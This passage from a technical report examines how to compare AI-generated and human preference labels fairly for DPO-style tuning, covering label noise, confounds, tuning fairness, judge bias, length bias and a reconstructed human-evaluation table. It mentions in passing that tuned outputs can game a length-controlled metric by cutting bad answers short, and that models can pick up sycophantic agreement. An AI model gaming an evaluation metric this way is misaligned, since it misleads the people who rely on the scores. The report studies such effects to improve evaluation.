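| Labeller's accuracy | Pool alone, if errors are random | Debiased, whatever the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 311 |
| 75% | 12,500 | 495 |
| 80% | 18,000 | 617 |
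| 90% | 32,000 | 1,220 |
| 95% | 40,500 | 2,381 |

When the labeller is less than about 75% accurate, the corrected loss is worth less than the 500 gold labels alone. Giving the pseudo-label terms less weight avoids this, but even with the best weight, a labeller with 60% accuracy raises the value of the 500 labels only to about 521. Xia and colleagues' theory leads to a similar conclusion, because their bound on DDPO's error shrinks as the labeller agrees with people more often. They also found that giving the human labels extra weight in a related method based on IPO improved the results in every comparison.

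Measured results for debiasing are better than this approximation predicts. In the two experiments with random reversals, DDPO came within two points of the model trained entirely on gold labels, although only a fifth of its pairs had reliable labels. Part of its lead over ordinary DPO may come from training toward a larger margin. When 68% of labels are correct and errors are random, ordinary DPO trains the model toward a margin of at most $\log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$, while the debiased loss, like DPO with clean labels, has no such limit. Training the mixed-label arm with a smaller $\beta$ would test this explanation, because the same margin would then allow a larger change in the model.

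The experiments also lack an arm trained only on the gold-labelled fifth of the data. In the simple noise model, that fifth is worth 20% of a fully gold-labelled set. Mixing it with the noisy labels reduces the average signal to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$, which makes the whole set worth $0.36^2$, or 13%. Training on the gold labels alone might therefore also have beaten the mixed-label baseline.

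Pham and colleagues include this arm, with mixed results. With the SDXL generator on FiFA-5K, adding 3,750 labels from a vision-language model and using DeDPO raised the score from 22.57 to 22.83. Human labels on every pair gave 22.84. At face value, the 3,750 machine labels were worth nearly as many human ones.

With SD1.5, however, DeDPO scored 21.91 with the vision-language model's labels and 21.90 with CLIP's, both slightly above the 21.88 from 5,000 human labels. CLIP's labels agree with people only about half the time, which is no better than chance. They can't be worth thousands of human labels, so something else in the method must have helped.

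One candidate is the extra weight on gold pairs. DeDPO is equivalent to training on altered labels. If labels are 0 and 1 and a quarter of the pairs are gold, a gold pair with a wrong pseudo-label gets a target of 4 instead of 1, or −3 instead of 0. With 500 gold pairs and a pool of 50,000, the targets would be 101 and −100. The loss on such a pair falls without limit as the margin grows, so a large model could keep reducing it by memorising a few hundred pairs.

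### From label counts to money

Practitioners pay for labels, so price matters as much as accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 per summary pair and a human label cost $0.67. Expert judgements can cost far more. The SSPO paper cites $10 to $30 per comparison.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between expensive true labels and cheaper judgements about which of two AI predictions is closer to the truth. It covers estimating statistical quantities rather than tuning language models, but the problem is similar. Some true labels are essential, because without them the estimate is not guaranteed to approach the right answer, however many judgements one buys. Whether to add the judgements depends on how much information they provide for their price.

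Suppose we have $1,000, the 2023 prices above and an AI labeller that is 90% accurate. The money would buy about 1,490 human labels or 16,700 AI labels. If the AI's errors were random, its labels would be worth about 10,700 human ones. If we don't trust the errors to be random and use the debiased loss, the best division is about 940 human-labelled pairs and a pool of 5,200. Together they are worth about 1,620 human labels, only 9% more than if we spent everything on human labels. At 80% accuracy, it would be better to buy only human labels. If AI labels cost a tenth of their 2023 price, the mixture at 90% accuracy would be worth about 2,800 human labels, so it makes sense to redo this calculation with current prices.

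In the running example, the probe saved about 700 gold labels, which would cost about $470 at $0.67 each and $14,000 at $20 each. We have to weigh this saving against the cost of tuning on 50,000 pairs instead of 1,200. Labelling the pool as a separate step also added about 70% to the tuning time, although Galatolo and Beloucif describe a way to avoid most of that. At $10 an hour for the hardware, a 47-hour run with the 14B model would use up the saving at the lower label price.

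## Differences in training other than the labels

Two arms can use the same number of gold labels but differ in who wrote their training text, which loss they use, which pairs they keep and how carefully the researchers tuned them. Each difference can change a win rate by several points.

### Text from a stronger model

A strong language model can help a weaker one by writing answers for it to imitate or by judging which of two answers is better. To measure the value of AI feedback, an experiment should change only the judging. But developers often fine-tuned their models on answers from GPT-3.5 and then collected feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the gain attributed to AI feedback came from this mismatch.

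They took prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and tuned base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The feedback arms used 10% of the prompts for SFT. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 compared an answer from the SFT model with one from the model that wrote the SFT data, and the researchers ran DPO on these pairs. The other arms used all the prompts for SFT. GPT-4 also judged the final models on AlpacaEval.

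| Writer of the SFT answers | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | often more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4 | none | as good as the row above or better, for every base model |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's answers alone |

The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues attribute virtually all of the gain from feedback to the weaker SFT text. This confound exaggerates a labelling method's benefit whenever the baseline imitates a weaker writer than the labeller. The control is to have the labeller write answers to the same prompts and fine-tune the baseline on those. In the later SSPO experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the extra text likewise accounted for most of that method's lead.

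Feedback still helped when the writer was weaker than the judge and the base model was strong enough. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, even when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests one reason imitation can work better than feedback. In the simulation, a student chose from 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from labelled pairs of the student's own answers, because those pairs contained few good answers to reinforce. Feedback could work better than imitation if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher.

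These results may not apply to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, while an AI judge may use more computation to read two answers than to write its own.

Galatolo and Beloucif avoid this confound by starting every arm from the same Alpaca-trained checkpoint.

### A different loss

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić) introduces confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), which changes both the label source and the loss. Its main claim is that a model tuned with CW-PO using 20% of the human labels in HH-RLHF scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary DPO using all of them. The score is the share of test prompts on which a reward model rates the tuned model's answer above the SFT checkpoint's.

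The labeller is a small language model with an extra output layer that gives each response a score $q$. It trains on the human-labelled pairs and labels the rest. The algorithm then multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight that depends on how far apart the two scores are:

$$C = 2\sigma(q_w - q_l) - 1$$

A pair whose scores differ by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.05, and one whose scores differ by 3 gets 0.91. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the weights, we need arms that change only the labels or only the weights. The paper's tables contain four of the six relevant arms, averaged here over harmlessness pairs, helpfulness pairs and the two combined.

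| Labels | Pairs and weights | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | all, equal weights | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Small model | all, equal weights | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Small model | surest 30%, equal weights | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Small model | all, confidence weights | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Human | surest 30%, equal weights | not tested | not tested |
| Human | all, confidence weights | not tested | not tested |

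Changing the labels alone added 1.0 and 0.4 points, and adding the weights raised the scores by a further 5.1 and 11.9. Most of the lead therefore came from the weights, which might have helped human labels just as much. The small model scores both responses in every pair, so researchers can calculate the same weight whether a human or the model picked the winner. Until someone tests human labels with these weights, the results can't support the claim that a small model's labels are better than human ones.

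The size of CW-PO's lead over human labels is uncertain because the human-label baseline differs between tables. On the combined dataset, OPT-1.3B scores 64.4% with human labels in the experiment above and 71.5% in another table that appears to describe the same arm. CW-PO scores 69.9%, which is 5.5 points above the first figure and 1.6 points below the second. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead is either 13.4 or 4.1 points, depending on which baseline is used. The 0.6-point lead in the main claim comes from a single run and is far smaller than these discrepancies.

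Afzali and colleagues also tried an alternative weight that ranges only from 0.5 to 1, so the surest pairs count at most twice as much as the least sure ones. With Qwen it scored 69.4%, 8.6 points above equal weights. Such a mild change is unlikely to have so large an effect, so the equal-weight runs may have differed in some other way.

The arms also started from different checkpoints because, as in Tao and Li's experiment, each model first went through SFT on the responses that its own labels marked as winners. If each arm is scored against its own checkpoint, an arm with better labels may face a stronger opponent, which would lower its score. Using one common checkpoint as both the starting point and the opponent removes this problem.

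CW-PO and Tao and Li's method differ in their labellers as well as their weights. On the combined dataset, CW-PO's labellers agreed with people on about 63 to 64% of pairs, while Afzali and colleagues' versions of Tao and Li's labellers agreed on 52 to 53%. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on those nearly random labels still gave a score of 72.0%, compared with 71.1% for human labels. A random-label control would show how much of either score depends on the labels.

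### Leaving out uncertain pairs

Many labelling methods drop the pairs the labeller is least confident about. This usually makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also changes which prompts the model trains on and how hard the pairs are.

Suppose a pool contains 500 harmlessness pairs and 500 helpfulness pairs. The labeller is right on 80% of the harmlessness pairs and 60% of the helpfulness pairs. The two responses in a pair differ in reward by an average of 1.5 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness. We keep the half of the pool on which the labeller is more confident, which contains 400 harmlessness pairs and 100 helpfulness pairs. For simplicity, we assume that the accuracy and average reward gap within each kind stay the same.

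| | Full pool | Kept half |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share about helpfulness | 50% | 20% |
| Label accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| Average reward gap | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Accuracy rose by 6 points although the labeller did no better on either kind of pair. The model is now trained on far fewer helpfulness prompts, and the kept pairs have clearer winners.

Suppose that a model trained on the kept half with pseudo-labels scores 63, and one trained on the full pool with gold labels scores 60. The method's apparent 3-point gain combines the effect of the pseudo-labels with the effect of training on only the kept pairs. A third model, trained with gold labels on the same kept pairs, separates the two. If it scores 66, training on only the kept pairs raised the score by 6 points and the pseudo-labels lowered it by 3. A fourth model, trained with gold labels on a random half, would show whether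 the 6-point gain came from the choice of pairs or from the smaller dataset. This distinction could matter for CW-PO's filtering experiment, where training on 30% of the pairs for the same number of passes also meant 70% fewer updates.

Choosing which prompts to train on can raise scores even when the label source stays the same. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's preferences vary across pairs of responses to the same prompt. They proved that prompts with little variation can produce only small DPO gradients. Using UltraFeedback's original labels, which they call human although GPT-4 supplied them, they found that training on the 10% of prompts with the most variation gave better results than training on the full dataset. A labelling method that happened to keep the same prompts could therefore beat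 training on the full gold-labelled dataset even if its labels were no better.

The choice of which responses to pair also matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and varied only the loser. A Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 43.1% when the loser was the lowest-scoring response, and 48.1% when the loser scored about two standard deviations below the average. The largest gap between winner and loser therefore did not give the best result, which is a reason to be careful with filters that favour the clearest pairs.

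Researchers can also choose which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many responses per prompt, which is cheap, and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. If an experiment combines a labelling method with a selection rule like this one, the gold-label arm should use the same rule.

Some uncertain pairs are hardly worth labelling. Afzali and colleagues give an HH-RLHF example in which both responses read "You're welcome." Removing such pairs can help an arm trained on gold labels too.

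### Settings that suit one label source

The learning rate, the constant $\beta$ and the number of updates determine how far preference tuning moves a model. The best distance depends on how accurate the labels are, so using identical settings for every arm favours whichever label source the researchers used to choose them. If the errors are random, the best margin for DPO is 1.1 when 75% of the labels are correct and 2.9 when 95% are, by the same formula as for label smoothing. Settings that take the model to a margin of about 1 therefore stop an arm with accurate labels too early, and settings that take it to about 3 move an arm with noisy labels too far.

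In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tuned five sizes of Qwen 3 with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ to measure how much these settings matter. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. The gain from DPO over the SFT checkpoint was only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT checkpoint.

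They then repeated a grid of nine settings, first run on the preference dataset Dolci, on UltraFeedback. The best setting on Dolci was also the best on UltraFeedback for the 0.6B model, but the worst of the nine for the 8B and 14B models. Each setting had only one training run, and the datasets differ in their text as well as their labels, so this is indirect evidence about label sources. Still, the result makes a single shared setting hard to defend, especially for large models.

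Default settings can also make a comparison misleading. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that the recommended learning rate for ORPO, another preference-tuning method, was too high for mathematical reasoning and significantly reduced performance. A baseline trained at that rate would have been easy to beat.

The remedy is to tune each arm separately with about the same effort. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO, then tried four learning rates with each method's two best settings. The paper's own method usually needed a larger $\beta$ than DPO, so a shared value would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

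Methods trained for the same number of updates can still differ in how well they are tuned. In one experiment, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained every method for 104 updates. It then tested two of its new variants at three learning rates and two training lengths, to see how sensitive the results were rather than to choose the best run. Testing DPO at the same six combinations would also have shown whether a better-tuned baseline narrows the gap between DPO and the new variants.

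Separate tuning does not necessarily require many full runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Validation loss was a much worse guide. On chat benchmarks, the setting with the lowest loss was, on average, more than halfway from the best result to the worst. If the validation labels are pseudo-labels, a model can also lower its loss by learning the labeller's mistakes.

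### Choosing checkpoints with the final judge

Researchers often save several checkpoints during training and report the best. If they choose the checkpoint using the same prompts and judge as in the final comparison, its score will tend to be too high. Picking the best of many confidence thresholds on the evaluation set, as Hauptvogel and colleagues did, tends to inflate the score for the same reason.

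With 500 prompts and 25% ties, the standard error is 3.9 points. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would on average score 6 points above its true value. Checkpoints from one run give similar answers to the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the inflation would be about 4 points, which is more than the probe's average lead over random labels with DPO on HH-RLHF.

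Selecting the best candidate on the same prompts used to compare the arms favours the arm with more candidates. A new method with ten checkpoints, five confidence thresholds and three learning rates has 150 chances to score well by luck, while a baseline from an earlier paper has one. Researchers can prevent this bias by selecting candidates on one set of prompts and comparing the arms on another. Both arms should also have the same number of candidates, since a larger search can find a model that really is better.

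### Winning because the other model broke

Preference tuning sometimes damages a model so badly that it repeats phrases or writes nonsense. A labelling method can then win because the baseline's training failed, as the IPO results suggested.

Suppose the method's model breaks down on a share $d_M$ of prompts and the baseline's on a share $d_B$, independently of each other. A broken answer loses to a normal one, and two broken answers tie. If $\delta$ is the method's net win rate on prompts where both models work, its overall net win rate is

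$$d_B - d_M + (1-d_B)(1-d_M)\,\delta$$

If the baseline breaks down on 15% of prompts and the method on 5%, two otherwise equal models would appear 10 points apart.

With IPO on HH-RLHF, Gemma 3 4B trained on the probe's labels won 21.0% of comparisons with the gold-label model, lost 6.0% and tied 73.0%. But the probe-label model also trailed its own SFT checkpoint by 46.2 points, so tuning probably damaged both models, the gold-label one slightly more.

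Galatolo and Beloucif mark the HH-RLHF comparisons in which one or both models sometimes wrote degenerate text, including four of the twenty comparisons against gold labels. These marks are useful, but readers also need to know which model wrote the degenerate text and how often. The marks also seem incomplete, because the paper describes degenerate outputs from Qwen 3 0.6B with DPO, yet none of the DPO comparisons has a mark.

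An SFT checkpoint can also be a faulty baseline. Afzali and colleagues show three examples of Reddit summaries by a CW-PO model and its checkpoint. In two of them, the checkpoint repeated instructions about summarising instead of writing a summary. Three examples are too few to show how common this was. If it was common, a high score against the checkpoint mainly means that tuning taught the model to attempt the task.

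Researchers can detect many failures automatically by looking for repeated phrases and for answers that reach the length limit. They should publish the failure rate for each arm and retune any arm that fails often. Leaving out the broken answers gives an estimate of $\delta$, but this estimate shouldn't replace the overall result, because users would see the broken answers too.

### Responses from the tuned model or from other models

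Most of the experiments so far used response pairs from existing datasets. In some methods, called on-policy training, the model being tuned writes the responses instead. These responses contain the mistakes the model makes, whereas lowering the probability of a response it would never write may change little. But a weak model may write few good responses. An experiment that compares AI labels on new responses with human labels on an old dataset could therefore favour either side for reasons unrelated to the labels.

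Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs with their own responses and on pairs with each other's. Llama won 45.0% of comparisons after training with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral won 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Both did slightly better with Mistral's responses, but each difference is only about one standard error. The choice of base model mattered far more than the source of the responses.

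Afzali and colleagues found a much larger effect when Qwen2.5-3B wrote new responses throughout training. The figures are percentage scores against the SFT checkpoint.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF, existing pairs | HH-RLHF, model's own pairs | TL;DR, existing pairs | TL;DR, model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-PO's small model | 61.3 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 46.2 |
| Separate reward model | not tested | 85.3 | not tested | 66.9 |

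They attribute the small model's lower scores to its training data, since it had learned from the datasets' responses and the tuned model's answers looked different. This is plausible, but we can't tell how much of the reward model's 30-point lead on HH-RLHF comes from handling new responses better and how much from being a better labeller in general. Using the reward model to label the existing pairs would separate the two. Another table gives 73.3% instead of 61.3% for what appears to be the same arm, so the drop on HH-RLHF may be larger than it looks here.

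The tuned model can also pick up the writers' habits. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), two teacher models supplied the responses for preference tuning. The tuned model's tendency to agree with users correlated with the ratio between the two teachers' tendencies, even though the training data was neutral. A labeller that usually prefers one writer's responses may therefore pass on habits it was not asked to judge.

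Galatolo and Beloucif used only existing responses, so their results don't show how well the probe would label answers from the model being tuned. Training on such answers (on-policy training) makes a same-pairs comparison impossible after the first update, because the models being compared begin to write different responses. A practical compromise is to generate all the responses in advance with the SFT checkpoint, then label the same pairs with the probe and with gold labels.

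## Bias in the judge and in the measure of quality

Even when two arms differ only in their labels, the comparison can be unfair because the judge may share one labeller's biases. If the labeller and the judge both favour bullet points, the tuned model learns to write them and wins, even if readers find its answers no more useful.

### How shared errors raise a score

Suppose a label source ranks answers by a score $L(y)$. In the derivation of DPO, the ideal tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda L(y)}$, where $\lambda = 1/\beta$. If a judge rates answers by $J(y)$, its average rating of the model changes with $\lambda$ at the rate

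$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[J] = \text{Cov}(L, J),$$

where the covariance is over the model's possible answers to a prompt. Now write each score as true quality plus an error, $L = Q + e_L$ and $J = Q + e_J$. If the errors are unrelated to quality, then

$$\text{Cov}(L, J) = \text{Var}(Q) + \text{Cov}(e_L, e_J)$$

True quality improves at the rate $\text{Var}(Q)$, and the second term is the extra increase in the judge's rating when the labeller makes the same mistakes as the judge. If quality and all the errors have a variance of 1, a labeller whose errors are independent of the judge's raises the judge's rating at a rate of 1. An equally accurate labeller whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's raises it at a rate of 1.5, although the answers improve no faster.

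A random-label control doesn't reveal a bias that the labeller shares with the judge. Random labels don't have that bias, so a labeller that favoured bullet points, as the judge does, would beat them even if its labels were unrelated to quality.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bonus. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned pretrained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each teacher's answers, giving three students per base model. The teachers then judged the students in pairwise comparisons on two benchmarks.

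Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of teacher $i$, and let $\bar w_i$ be the average of the win rates that the student gets from the two teachers. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{ii} - \bar w_i}{\bar w_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right]$$

If two students are equally good and there are no ties, a score of 20% means that each student wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher.

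| Teachers | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with a large effect include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar responses when used as judges, in which case swapping one for the other would not remove a bias they share.

These students imitated their teachers' text, whereas most of the experiments in this report change only the labels. To test the effect of labels alone, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written data, sampled two responses per prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini each label the pairs, and ran DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student imitated the teachers' text.

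A score of 5.2% is still large enough to matter. It means that when two models are equally good, a model's own labeller gives it a win rate of 52.6%, or a net win rate of +5.2 points. With DPO on HH-RLHF, the probe's average lead over random labels was only 3.4 points. However, the size of the effect is uncertain, because the 5.2% comes from one pair of models and the score averages 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other.

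Using a model related to the teacher as the judge reduced the bias. In the fine-tuning experiment, the score was 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers and 2.8% with judges from an older series.

Hiding which model wrote an answer is unlikely to help. Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, and the judges did about as well as chance. But a small classifier could tell which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

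*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports no such effect in an AI dental hygiene coach. The researchers trained two models on the same Claude-generated data and compared a Claude judge's scores with a GPT judge's. If training on more of this data increased favouritism, the Claude judge's scores should have risen relative to the GPT judge's for both models, but no metric showed this. The test could still have missed a bias already at full strength with the smallest training set of 1,000 examples.

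### Judges from the same model family

A judge may also favour models from its own family, whatever labels they were trained on. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts. No judge rated its own answers. On average, a family received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

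They measured bias by holding fixed the family that wrote the answers and varying the judge. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, confuses bias with quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge almost none, largely because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. With their method, both judges had a bias of 7.6 points.

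In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) separated bias from quality by predicting each AI judge's scores from human ratings. They then checked whether the judge scored its own answers, or those of models from the same family, higher than predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. A judge may also wrongly prefer its own answer only because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge wrongly prefers its own answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from another model.

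Galatolo and Beloucif used Qwen 2.5 14B to judge five models, two of them from the Qwen 3 family. Both arms of each comparison come from the same base model, so any fixed bonus the judge gives Qwen text would cancel out. Such a bonus would be a serious problem if they had compared Qwen's answers with Llama's.

The bonus may differ slightly between the arms. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assign higher probability to text from their own model family, and that accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. An arm that stays closer to its Qwen checkpoint may keep more of this high-probability wording.

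The probe reads Qwen 3's activations, so it might share preferences with a Qwen judge. If so, the probe's lead over random labels should be larger for the two Qwen models. With DPO on HH-RLHF, their net leads were +5.0 and −3.4 points, compared with +3.2 to +6.6 for the other three models. These results give no evidence of a Qwen-specific advantage, though five models are too few to rule out a small one.

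Galatolo and Beloucif use an aligned model as the judge, although they argue that aligned models are poor judges of non-mainstream preferences. They acknowledge this tension and write that most of the judges they tried would usually pick the same winner. But those judges were other Llama and Qwen models, which may share the same bias toward mainstream preferences.

### Length and style

The best-known bias that labellers and judges share is a preference for longer responses. If both overrate length, their errors contain the same term, and a model trained on the labels gets a higher score from the judge by writing more.

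Human labels can also have this effect. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset, made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), answers from a model trained on GPT-4o's labels were about 200 characters longer than those from a model trained with a rule that prefers the larger model's response.

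Judges differ in how they treat length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four models, the exception being Skywork. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In the first, the longer answer only adds filler, while in the second, the longer answer is complete and the shorter one is cut off. Claude tended to penalise the filler but preferred the complete answer 96% of the time. Such a judge gives little reward to a labeller that only teaches a model to pad its answers.

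Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that length can easily change a win rate. They compared a version of GPT-4 with itself, so its normal win rate was 50%. Asking it for as much detail as possible raised the win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

Their correction uses logistic regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For a tuned model and a baseline, it predicts the chance of a win as

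$$\sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{sd}} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ measures the tuned model's advantage, $\Delta\text{len}$ is its answer's length minus the baseline's, and $\text{sd}$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures the effect of length, and $\psi\gamma_x$ accounts for the prompt's difficulty. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts.

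Suppose $\theta$ and $\psi$ are zero and $\phi = 1$. If the tuned model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the predicted chance of a win is $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%, but the length-controlled rate is 50%. In the GPT-4 experiment, the correction narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

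Human ratings may need the same correction. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels in their summary experiment. The two tuned models wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, while the SFT checkpoint's averaged 132. A similar regression gave these human win rates, in percent.

| Comparison | Uncorrected | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT checkpoint | 71 | 59 |
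| Human labels against SFT checkpoint | 73 | 61 |
| AI labels against human labels | 50 | 47 |

Adjusting for summary length removed more than half of each tuned model's lead over the checkpoint. It hardly changed the comparison between label sources, because models trained on either source wrote summaries of about the same length. The checkpoint comparison is therefore more vulnerable to length bias in this experiment.

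Length control leaves several problems in place:

- It doesn't correct for lists, tone or a judge's preference for its own family, although researchers can add other measurable features to the regression.
- Some answers are longer because they include something useful, and the correction can remove credit for that too.
- If one arm's answers are almost always longer, the regression has few pairs of similar length to learn from and has to extrapolate.
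- A model can exploit the correction by cutting its bad answers short, so that the regression blames their length. Dubois and colleagues raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% this way. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced it to 12.2%.

Galatolo and Beloucif don't report answer lengths. The omission matters most on Nectar, where the probe's errors tended to involve responses of different lengths. They could calculate length-controlled win rates from the existing answers and verdicts without new training.

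### Gold reward models

Some researchers treat a reward model's score as the true quality of an answer, as Tao and Li did with their gold reward. Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects and puts all the experimental arms on one scale.

But a reward model is trained on somebody's labels. If it also labelled the training pairs, $e_L$ and $e_J$ are identical and the bias in the method's favour is as large as possible. If it was trained on the same human labels as the gold-label arm, it may give higher scores to responses that match the annotators' habits, which would favour that arm instead. Training it on other pairs from the same dataset doesn't fully remove this bias, because the same annotators may have labelled those too.

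Reward models also have length biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether the models preferred correct answers to incorrect ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are percentage accuracies for three of the five models.

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
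| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

The DeBERTa reward model did better when the correct answer was long, and the other two reward models did better when it was short. If one labeller's preferences train a model to be brief and another's train it to be thorough, the choice of reward model could decide which labeller scores higher.

In the 8B experiment in *BA-DPO*, the reward model's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for the method with the longest answers. The paper's own method, which reduces length bias, scored 6.1, compared with 6.5 for DPO. *BA-DPO* acknowledges that this gap can't be separated from the effect of its method's shorter answers.

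The safest gold reward model is built on a different base model from the labeller's and trained on the preferences of annotators who labelled none of the training pairs. Researchers can also use a second reward model with the opposite length bias. If both models rank the arms in the same order, length bias is less likely to explain the ranking.

### Agreement with held-out labels

Checking how well each label source, or a reward model trained on it, predicts held-out human labels avoids the need to judge generated answers, but it can rank the sources in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues compared a basic and a more detailed labelling prompt for summaries. Raters preferred the language model trained with the detailed prompt's labels, but the reward model trained on those labels predicted 74.2% of held-out human preferences, compared with 77.9% for the basic prompt.

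One reason is that held-out labels reflect the annotators' habits. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the longer response in 20% of pairs and are right in the rest. A reward model that reproduces this habit can match every label, while one that always scores the better response higher matches only 80%. The second would train a better language model despite its lower accuracy on the held-out labels.

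The responses can also change. Held-out pairs usually come from older models or from the SFT checkpoint, while tuning pushes the model towards answers that its reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates an unusual phrase that is rare in the held-out pairs, its accuracy on those pairs will barely drop, but the tuned model may learn to use the phrase everywhere. The final comparison should therefore use the tuned models' own answers.

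### The human evaluation in the running example

The table compares the results of Galatolo and Beloucif's human evaluation with the AI judge's. I reconstructed the sample sizes, and the 95% intervals depend on them.

| Model, method and baseline | Possible sample | People: W / T / L (%) | People's net lead | AI judge's net lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO, gold | 23 | 21.7 / 17.4 / 60.9 | −39 (−73 to −6) | −43.0 |
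| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO, gold | 86 | 20.9 / 14.0 / 65.1 | −44 (−61 to −27) | −27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO, gold | 21 | 76.2 / 4.8 / 19.0 | +57 (+23 to +91) | −10.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO, random | 50 | 42.0 / 30.0 / 28.0 | +14 (−9 to +37) | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO, random | 32 | 28.1 / 43.8 / 28.1 | 0 (−26 to +26) | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO, random | 38 | 52.6 / 21.1 / 26.3 | +26 (−1 to +53) | −25.6 |

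250 is probably the total number of comparisons, not the number for each result. The sizes above fit all the percentages and add up to 250, although other combinations may fit too.

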